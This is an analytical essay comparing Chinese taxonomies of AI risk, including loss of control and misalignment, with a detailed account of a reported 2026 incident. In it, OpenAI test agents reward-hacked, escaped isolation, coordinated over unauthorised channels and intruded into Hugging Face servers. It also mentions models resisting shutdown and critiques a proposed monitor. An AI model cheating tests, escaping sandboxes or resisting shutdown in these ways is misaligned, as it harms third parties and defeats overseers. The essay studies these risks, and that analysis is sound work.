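Some of the causes they describe are flaws inside the system. A model may learn from biased data, or fit its training data so closely that it performs badly on new cases. If a government relies on such a model, its policy may fail, and rumours and disorder may follow. This resembles CAICT's 2024 account of endogenous risks that extend outwards.

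Their example of recommendation software is different because, from the company's point of view, nothing has gone wrong. The software gives users what they like, which is often entertainment, and official views lose their audience. A company and a regulator could therefore disagree about whether the software has a fault.

Zhang and Xu do not discuss an AI system that people cannot stop. They come closest when they cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people cannot foresee a technology's harmful effects early on, and by the time the effects appear, society depends on the technology too much to control it easily. They judge that AI in politics is still some way from this point. Even when a society depends on a technology this much, an operator might still be able to switch off any single program.

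Zhang and Xu's evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite a 2018 survey by the American company Unisys, in which nearly 19% of Americans were unwilling to vote in the midterm elections for fear that outsiders would compromise the voting system. They conclude that AI can influence people's political views through the media, but the survey result concerns trust in the voting system. They also cite 30 "deepfake" videos from the 2019 tensions between India and Pakistan. By their own account, most of these showed 2017 protests passed off as new, which does not require AI.

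Liu Weibing (2024), who teaches Marxism at Fudan University, comes closer to the endogenous and derivative categories in *人工智能时代意识形态风险的生成逻辑与科学防范* ("How Ideological Risk Arises in the AI Era and How to Prevent It"). He traces ideological risk to AI's technical logic (技术逻辑) and to the logic of its application (应用逻辑), which includes commercial use and misuse. This division resembles TC260's inherent and application classes, but Liu expects a "socialist application logic" to remove the root of the risk. For him, then, the deeper cause is who uses AI and for what purpose.

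Other scholars classify risks by who is harmed. In *人工智能赋能数字政府建设的安全风险及应对策略研究* ("Security Risks of AI in Digital Government and Responses"), the legal scholars Kang Jingtao and Wang Tong (2024) distinguish risks to the state, the government, society and the individual. This helps officials decide whom to protect, but a leak of citizens' records, whatever its cause, could harm all four at once.

National security scholars may also worry about a country having too little AI. In *A Reshaped World?*, scholars from Huaqiao University argue that leadership in AI will affect how countries share global power, because it brings influence over technical standards, higher productivity and control of information. A country that falls behind has a security problem even if no AI system has failed or harmed anyone there, so neither endogenous nor derivative security describes the problem well.

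### Endogenous security without its partner

Three articles in one 2024 issue of the technology journal 智能物联技术 divide the subject in unrelated ways. Gui Changni (2024), of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, puts 内生安全 in the title of *人工智能内生安全治理及发展趋势研究* ("Governance of AI's Endogenous Security and Its Trends"). The journal's English version of the title omits the term, using only "Safety Governance".

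Gui writes that governance must follow AI's endogenous security characteristics (内生的安全特性), which are technical, basic and related to application. TC260 separates application risks from endogenous ones, but Gui counts application characteristics as endogenous. The abstract does not pair the term with 衍生 or mention loss of control. It recommends stability, explainability and transparency, which developers can build in, so Gui's usage partly resembles Wu's.

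In the same issue, Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024) attribute most of today's existential risk to goal deviation (目标偏差), a term close to misalignment. Their article, *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, links it to existing problems with algorithms and employment, and presents human extinction as a possible end point. In their account, as in CAICT's, an internal cause leads to social harm, but their abstract uses neither category name. They note that the gravest risks depend on general or superhuman AI, which still faces obstacles.

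In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, Li Yan (2024), of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, divides the questions that scholars should ask into two groups. "Sense of security" (安全感) covers why AI matters to national security and how AI affects it, while "securitization" (安全化) covers how to protect national security in practice. A hallucination or a wave of job losses would raise questions from both groups.

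*Systemic Risk Governance for Artificial Intelligence Development* objects to sorting risks by type. It applies China's "holistic approach to national security" (总体国家安全观), the official doctrine that treats security in different fields as connected. It proposes replacing "typed risks" (类型化风险) with "node risks" (节点风险), so that regulators look at the points where AI connects with other systems.

The objection has some force in the hospital example. A wrong dose, a data leak and a failed order could all pass through the same connection between the chatbot and the hospital's records, and a regulator who filed them under three types might miss that shared connection. The article also uses 内生 in yet another sense. Its "endogenous mechanism" (内生机理) refers to how systemic risk arises in a system that includes much more than the AI software.

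In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue that no one, including regulators, can accurately predict what risks AI will pose or where they will appear, which is another reason for caution about fixed lists.

### Black swans and grey rhinos

Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, warns of an AI "Chernobyl" in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*. He argues that modernisation produces forces that obstruct it, and sees the Chernobyl nuclear accident as painful proof of this.

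Weng describes two forms of AI security risk. A "black swan" (黑天鹅) is a sudden crisis that is hard to foresee, such as a fatal diagnosis whose reasoning nobody can trace. A "grey rhino" (灰犀牛) is a visible, growing threat, such as racial bias in facial recognition, which people excuse out of habit or for profit.

Black swans and grey rhinos do not correspond to endogenous and derivative security. Weng attributes both kinds of event to AI's technical characteristics, and in his examples of both, the people harmed are outside the system. The two differ in whether there was warning. With the same chatbot fault, the hospital's tenfold dose would be a black swan if nobody had expected it, but a grey rhino if nurses had reported smaller errors for months and managers had ignored them.

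Weng explains the risks through two mechanisms. The first is a gap in understanding between people and AI. Doctors cannot follow how an AI reached a diagnosis, and the AI cannot explain the ethical choices in it, so people may swing between blind obedience and suspicion. The second is that automated decisions can be irreversible. If a car detects a pedestrian, calculates a path and brakes within a tenth of a second, nobody has time to correct a faulty sensor.

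In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi Haotian (2025), an international relations scholar at Peking University, classifies relations between countries over AI by the level of risk and by how easily the risk can be identified (风险可识别度). He writes that technical problems are usually easy to identify, while complex interactions and long-term indirect effects are not. This distinction is close to the one between endogenous and derivative security, though he does not use those terms. The match is imperfect because some technical faults, such as backdoors, are very hard to find, and some indirect effects, such as layoffs, are obvious.

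### Safeguards against an AI "Chernobyl"

Weng sees two stages in ordinary risk control. Authorities watch a danger develop (process), then choose measures against the expected damage (outcome). He adds a first stage, which examines the source of the risk (主体, "agent" in his English abstract), and a final stage, which follows the effects on later generations. He sets out three principles to connect the four stages.

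| Principle | Stages it connects | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Agent to process | Independent audits; systems that display their intentions; records of where data came from |
| Prevention | Process to outcome | Adjustable safety thresholds; physical cut-offs; simpler backup systems |
| Blocking | Outcome to later process | Energy taxes; compensation for past ethical harm; retraining for displaced workers |

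The last row covers much of the derivative class in TC260's Framework 2.0, including energy use and lost jobs. Weng groups these harms together because people today would pass them on to their descendants.

Weng places loss of control under prevention. His worst case (最坏情形) is an AI that breaks through human control and brings down values, science and social order together. He argues that because people cannot reliably predict how AI will develop, designers should treat such scenarios as certain to happen, however improbable they seem. This argument supports preparing for the scenario but does not show that it is likely. It also does not help a society decide how much to spend on this danger compared with others, since every worst case would count as certain.

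Weng does not say which of his two forms, black swan or grey rhino, the worst case takes. A sudden seizure of control sounds like a black swan, but he also writes that worst cases often grow out of everyday risks, which would make this one a grey rhino. The second reading explains why he wants routine protection as well as emergency measures.

His technical measures include constant monitoring of an AI's decision logic, an ethics check the AI cannot bypass, and a physical cut-off that, like Fang's hoop, works independently of the algorithm.

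Weng also wants developers to bear lifelong responsibility for extreme risks. Robot makers would pay a deposit proportional to the damage their machines could do. Models that can write code on their own, which would now include most leading models, would undergo monthly audits. If any region detected an extreme risk, authorities could freeze the relevant functions of similar systems worldwide until they had assessed them. He does not explain how rival governments would agree to this.

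He wants to build in the rule that "loss of control means self-destruction" (失控即自毁), so that an AI restrains itself before it crosses the boundary. It is doubtful that an AI would respond this way. The threat can deter only a system that acts to preserve itself, but such a system also has a reason to disable the mechanism, and the 2025 experiments that CAICT cites showed some models resisting shutdown.

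For everyday protection, Weng recommends using several different kinds of safeguards, and compares this to carrying climbing ropes made of different materials. Developers would offer at least three technically distinct solutions for each point of risk. The principle is close to Wu's, but Weng applies it to whole safety plans. A city might keep a basic offline system that could supply water and electricity if its newest software became unsafe.

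He ends with a proposal that he admits sounds like science fiction. Certain people in fields essential to society would live completely apart from AI, like the "Wallfacers" in the *Three-Body* novels, so that no AI could learn how they think.

### Risk in the relation between people and AI

Weng traces the risk to AI's technical characteristics. In the Fudan University report *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"), Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) instead trace it to the relationship between people and AI.

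They distinguish empirical risk (经验性风险) from ontological risk (存在论风险). Empirical risks, which include hallucination, misuse and deception, come with narrow and general AI. Ontological risk comes with superintelligence and concerns a change in how people exist and live. It is broader than "existential risk" in the sense of extinction, because humanity could survive but live in a fundamentally different way.

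The report calls the new danger "spherical risk" (球状风险), after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's theory that people always live within shared spaces, or spheres, that shape who they are. These spheres range in size from a mother and child to a nation. Yang and colleagues argue that a person and an AI also form a sphere. The risk is instability within that sphere, so it does not lie solely in either the software or the outside world.

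Their main example is a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in 2025 and killed himself about two months later. His father sued Google. Yang and colleagues blame a distorted relationship in which only the user had feelings or could bear responsibility, and argue that neither a technical fault nor the user's psychology is a sufficient explanation. They present the chatbot's manipulation as fact and do not mention a court finding. CAICT classed a similar lawsuit as derivative because of who was harmed.

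The example also weakens the report's division. Gemini in 2025 was not superintelligent, so if it could create spherical risk, that risk can arise without superintelligence. It may depend more on how closely people live with AI than on how intelligent the AI is.

Yang and colleagues also object to ranking risks by level, as Framework 2.0 does, because a ranking does not show how a small danger grows into a large one. They prefer to model risk on the ancient story of the physician Bian Que, who watched a ruler's illness spread from the skin to the bone marrow while the ruler refused treatment. Applied to AI, this means ethical guidance may be enough at first, but later stages need compulsory rules and finally the law.

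As a remedy, they propose an "ethicist AI" (伦理学家AI) that detects moral conflicts and refers the hardest ones to people. A monitor compares the working model with a reference model as each new token (a word or part of a word) arrives:

Friction = sum of (working model's prediction loss − reference model's prediction loss)

Prediction loss is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. If the total passes a threshold, the system stops and a second program examines the conflict. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public decides any case the program cannot resolve.

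The sample code sets the threshold at 0.5. If the working model gave a token a probability of 50% and the reference model gave it 80%, the difference in loss would be about 0.47 using natural logarithms, so two such tokens in succession would stop the system. A harmless message full of rare drug names might do this, but the hospital's ordering agent could accurately predict every word of an excessive order and cause no friction. The formula measures unfamiliarity, which is a poor substitute for testing whether a goal is wrong. The report aims to catch at least 90% of conflicts but gives no trial results.

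Yang and colleagues mention loss of control (失控) several times, mostly in passing. One passage lists it with misuse as something that happens when people use ordinary AI as a tool. Elsewhere they write that superintelligence raises the question of whether humans can keep overall control. They assume that humans could not overpower a superintelligence, so they propose a contract between humans and AI that would give it one vote, equal to any person's. They argue that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command that humans would lack the power to enforce.

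The same assumption is a problem for the committee. If people cannot compel a superintelligence to obey, they need some other reason to expect it to stop and wait while the committee decides.

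## Where misalignment and loss of control fall

Li Qiang found no Chinese definition of 失控 (loss of control) written for AI, so his glossary entry for Tsinghua's CISS starts from ordinary usage. In general Chinese, the word means the opposite of control (控制), so anything that falls short of what control requires is a loss of control. Li writes that control requires people to assess a thing clearly and accurately and to correct its course.

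His definition has two dimensions, either of which is enough: a system stops following set rules or human will, or people lose the ability to manage it. A diagram in the glossary puts "loss of control" and "absolute control" at opposite ends of a scale. The scale suits the second dimension, since people can lose the ability to manage a system gradually.

Either condition can occur without the other. The hospital chatbot's wrong dose met only the first, since the staff could still switch the chatbot off. The ordering agent would meet only the second if it bought exactly what the hospital wanted for ten years and, by then, nobody on the staff knew how to check an order or place one by hand. The agent would still be following human will, but people could not supervise it effectively.

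Li also records a narrower term, behavioural loss of control (行为失控), from a 2025 white paper on AI agents. It describes an agent that leaves its preset course because of a mismatched objective function, poor resource management or "evolutionary drift", with unpredictable physical consequences. A mismatched objective function is a form of misalignment. The term spans endogenous and derivative security because it combines a fault in the agent with an effect in the physical world. A strict reading would exclude an agent that only stole data.

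### Three tests

Jia and colleagues offer one reason why classifications of AI risk disagree. They divide earlier research into source-oriented work (来源导向), which traces a risk to data, algorithms or models, and result-oriented work (结果导向), which starts from harm to fairness, rights or culture. Engineers use the first kind to repair systems, and people who write ethical and policy rules use the second. Jia and colleagues argue that neither kind connects the technical root of a risk to its social consequences. They sort the 523 cases in their own study by a further criterion, the event that triggers the risk.

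An author can therefore classify a risk by its cause, its trigger or the people it harms, and the choice can reverse the label. In 2019 CAICT put adversarial examples among the risks that AI itself faces, because they exploit the model's tendency to learn statistical associations rather than causes. It put bias among the risks that the application of AI causes, and illustrated it with people who were harmed, such as immigrants with weak English whom credit software from the financial technology company Zest wrongly treated as bad credit risks.

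Jia and colleagues, who sort by trigger, do the opposite: they class adversarial examples as application security and bias as endogenous.

CAICT and Jia et al. could agree on every fact about a biased credit model and still label it differently, so a combined count of the endogenous cases in both texts would be meaningless.

Jia and colleagues compare endogenous security to a person's physical constitution (体质) and application security to immunity (免疫力). The first determines whether a model is reliable and well disposed, and the second protects it from outside harm. They accept that the two affect each other, because outsiders can trigger, exploit or amplify an internal weakness. But the comparison doesn't cover a healthy person who injures someone else, which is closer to what happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

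### Four cases

In that month OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Agents escaped their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and was running with reduced safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took full control of at least one machine and accessed credentials and some internal data.

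The agents were trying to pass the test by looking for the answers instead of solving the problems. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend. Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating. They carried on because some had read a public description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

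Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

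Chinese-language newspapers called this 失控 (loss of control). *AI失控︱OpenAI旗下AI代理自行入侵初创公司* (2026), a report by Hong Kong's 星岛头条, described an agent that escaped human control (脱离人类控制) while trying to finish its task. In September, 林's *OpenAI最强大模型遭停训，多起AI失控事件曝光* (2026) used the same word for several incidents at OpenAI.

The label fits Li's definition. The agents departed from what OpenAI intended, and OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until an alert on 19 July, when it began stopping the test runs. Supervision had failed for days, although OpenAI could still intervene. The incident fits less well with Li's starting point, a passage in Framework 2.0 about an AI that becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. Some agents began to collect access and information for the group's benefit, but that does not require self-awareness.

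The table applies the three tests to this incident and three other cases. CAICT and Jia et al. classified prompt injection themselves, but the other entries extend their tests to cases they did not discuss.

| Case | Where the cause lies | What triggers the event | Who suffers the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model has an unintended goal but has harmed no one | Endogenous: the goal came from training | No event yet; endogenous if the model acts on the goal unprompted | No one, so there is nothing to sort |
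| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Endogenous, though weak isolation contributed | Endogenous: no outsider manipulated the agents | Derivative: another company |
| An instruction hidden in a web page makes an agent leak data | Endogenous: the model takes text it reads for a command | Application: an attacker wrote the instruction | Derivative: the people whose data leaks |
| People gradually hand decisions to an accurate AI | Derivative: the cause is in habits and institutions | No clear category: there is neither a fault nor an attack | Derivative: people lose skill and authority |

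No case gets the same answer from all three tests. The last entry in the trigger column depends on which of Jia and colleagues' definitions of application security a reader uses. The broader definition, which includes mistaken use and changes in a model's surroundings, might cover a hospital that relies too heavily on its chatbot.

### The cause in training

OpenAI's account considerably supports the endogenous placement. During a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts at complicated cheating became more frequent, and the training reinforced them. OpenAI writes that this may have made the model more inclined to cheat in July. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during the run. OpenAI believes the agents generalised it from exercises where they were supposed to work together.

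Weng described a similar process in 2025. He wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to repeat whatever earns a reward, can make a small initial deviation grow into settled behaviour. He located this process inside the AI system, but did not call it endogenous.

A further argument, which Weng does not make, is that a model with an unintended goal is dangerous before it harms anyone, much like a car with a faulty brake that nobody has driven yet. A regulator who sorted problems only by who had suffered harm would have no category for the model during this period, when its developer could most easily correct it.

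The best reply is that training was only part of the cause. The same model might have cheated on a test without harming anyone if it had been properly isolated. The evaluation also made matters worse. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

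CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's technical report covers the lessons for alignment and security in separate chapters. A company can have a misaligned model but sound security, or an aligned model but weak security, and the intrusion required weaknesses in both.

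The system's boundary is also unclear. OpenAI found that agents took on goals from messages that other agents had posted. Such a goal comes from outside the agent that reads the message, much as in prompt injection, but from inside the system if all 1,200 agents count as one. An investigator has to set the boundary before classifying the cause as internal or external.

"Unintended" requires a similar decision about whose intentions count. Suppose the company that built the hospital's ordering agent deliberately trained it to put full shelves first, because most of its customers want that. The hospital would call the agent misaligned, while the company would say the training had worked. The problem may then be that the hospital bought an unsuitable product, and an engineer would find no fault in the model.

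### Harm outside the system

A defender of the derivative placement can start from Li's second dimension, which describes people's abilities rather than the software. A model stored on a disk does nothing, so control matters only once an organisation runs it and gives it tools, money or authority. In TC260's worst case, an AI gathers outside resources and competes with people for control, and both depend on things outside the model.

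Gradual dependence is the clearest example because it can happen without any technical fault. Yang and colleagues argue that risk often builds up through repeated interaction rather than coming from an outside shock. One of their examples is a driver who must be ready to take over from an automated car. Better engineering would make emergencies rarer, but as the car becomes more reliable, the driver becomes less alert and handles the remaining emergencies worse.

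Yang and colleagues also compare society's position to Faust's bargain with the devil. People give up their own reasoning and their role as moral agents in return for higher productivity, accurate predictions and false protection from blame. This protection helps explain why the process is hard to reverse. A doctor may find it easier to defend a mistake made by following an AI's advice than one made by overruling it.

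Yang and colleagues place this risk in the relationship between person and AI, so calling it derivative security is an interpretation. But it is closer to derivative than to endogenous security, because repairing the software would not remove it.

The July incident is hard to reconcile with this view. TC260's term 应用衍生 ties the derivative class to the application of AI, but OpenAI was still testing the main model and did not plan to release it. An evaluation could count as an application too, because it gives a model tools and a task. But if every run of a model counts as an application, nearly all harm from any fault will come through application, and the term will no longer distinguish between classes of risk.

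Dependence may also have causes inside the software. Yang and colleagues note that AI systems influence people through interface design, default options and the order of suggestions. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for satisfying its users could end up with one that discourages them from checking its answers. Misalignment would then be part of the reason people hand over decisions, and the developer could address it.

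### A chain from one to the other

CAICT's 2024 description of endogenous risks that extend outwards suggests a third placement, in which a misaligned goal is the endogenous start of a process and the harm from lost control is its derivative end. Weng describes such a process more fully and calls it a digital "butterfly effect" (蝴蝶效应). Reinforcement learning fixes an error in place inside the system, while outside it each decision starts a new chain of causes and effects, and AIs that work together may behave in ways that nobody could predict from any one of them. Weng published this point about groups of AIs a year before 1,200 agents at OpenAI began sharing their discoveries.

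The table below divides the July incident into stages. The first two columns follow OpenAI's account. The last is a judgement about who could have intervened, which OpenAI does not make in these terms.

| Stage | What happened | Who could have intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Training, May and June | Cheating and unauthorised communication increased, and training reinforced the cheating | OpenAI as developer |
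| Warning signs, late May to early July | One team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet, but those who led the response to a July security problem did not know how much this mattered | OpenAI's managers |
| Evaluation, from 8 July | Agents with reduced safeguards worked on tasks that no model had solved | OpenAI as operator |
| Intrusion, 10 to 13 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, within its own network |
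| Disclosure, 16 to 21 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI announced its own part five days later | A regulator, through rules on reporting |

OpenAI controlled three of the five stages, and it conceded in its report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face had fewer options because it was not OpenAI's customer in this evaluation, so it could not have avoided the risk by declining to use the model.

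Hugging Face's defence also involved enabling security. According to 星岛头条, leading American models refused to process the data the company needed to analyse because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. This safeguard against misuse hindered a defensive use of AI, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu that it could run on its own machines.

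Treating harm as a series of stages lets people prevent it without first agreeing on its category, since blocking any one stage may be enough. But some stages are more valuable to block than others. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but the model would have remained just as inclined to cheat and could have exploited another gap in the defences. Retraining could remove the inclination, but a developer may not be able to tell whether it has. OpenAI has announced stricter alignment requirements, stronger isolation and more monitoring of the models' reasoning.

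The chain does not describe all four cases. A harmless model with an unintended goal has only the first link, and gradual dependence may have only the last. Prompt injection starts with an attacker outside the model, exploits a weakness in the model and causes harm outside it. Even in the OpenAI case, the process ran partly in reverse, because agents earned rewards for their actions in their environment during training, and those rewards then changed the model.

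A more serious objection is that every accident has a chain of causes. Weng considers a medical AI that recommends the wrong treatment because of skewed training data, and asks whether the data provider, the algorithm engineer or the hospital is responsible. Small deviations at several stages may have added up to the error, so each party can blame the next. The AI has no legal personality, and its designers could not fully foresee what it would do.

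### Who would have to act

Li's glossary includes two tests for when a state is legally responsible for the conduct of others. A state has overall control (总体控制) of an armed group if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. Effective control (有效控制) requires proof that the state directly ordered the acts in question. Li suggests that both tests could apply by analogy, with an AI system in place of the armed group.

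He does not apply them to particular incidents, but they separate two of the four cases well. OpenAI trained and equipped its agents and organised the evaluation, so it arguably had overall control. It did not order the break-in, so it lacked effective control. In a prompt injection, the attacker orders the act directly and gains effective control of it, while the company running the agent keeps overall control. The term "loss of control" describes the company's position but omits that the attacker has gained the control the company lost.

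The choice of test affects liability. If developers answered only for acts they had ordered, losing control of a model would excuse them from responsibility for it. The overall control test avoids that result for a company that runs its own evaluation, but it works less well for one that sells a model and knows little about how customers use it.

An endogenous label points to the developer, who can change the training and test the result. But the developer also holds most of the evidence. METR has called for outside researchers to investigate root causes in such cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months, much longer than the six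 days Wijk and colleagues had. Without a right of access, a regulator that assigns duties by cause must therefore accept the developer's explanation.

Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, gives a political reason for the same caution. Dong argues that whoever defines AI risk also influences what governments regulate and who takes part. The American emphasis on existential risk from frontier models, for instance, makes large American companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Dong does not discuss endogenous security, but the label could have a similar effect, because it makes developers responsible for the problem and gives them a strong claim to expertise on it. Dong adds that risks still need sound research and practical safeguards, however people define them.

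The category a risk falls under does not always determine who must act on it. Framework 2.0 classes loss of control as derivative, yet one of the measures Li quotes from it is for developers to test regularly whether a model could pose that risk. Another is to use guardrails (安全护栏), which filter a model's inputs and outputs to stop prompt attacks, among other things. A developer could build such filters into a service, and a hospital could add its own. The hospital would also have to decide which records and payments the agent could reach, which the agent's developer may not know.

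Jia and colleagues want legislation to settle who is responsible when AI is used in high-risk settings. Yang and colleagues favour clear chains of responsibility, logs, audits and certification, along with a rule that a human is ultimately responsible in such settings. In their own example of the automated car, that last rule could put the blame on a driver whose alertness the car has weakened. The rule would be fairer if the carmaker also had to show that an ordinary driver can take over in time.

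When people gradually come to depend on AI, a regulator or an employer may have to act even though the developer has done nothing wrong. Weng proposes requiring medical advice systems to pause for a doctor's review after a set number of answers, and requiring diagnostic AI to always leave part of the diagnosis to a doctor. He also suggests minimum shares of human work in certain jobs, such as kindergarten teaching. These rules would keep people in practice, but they would not show whether people were still paying attention.

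The hospital's records might not show it either. If pharmacists rejected ten of the agent's orders in January and none in June, the agent may have improved or the pharmacists may have stopped reading. The hospital could find out by slipping a few obviously wrong orders into the queue, with a block to keep them from reaching a supplier, and counting how many the pharmacists catch.
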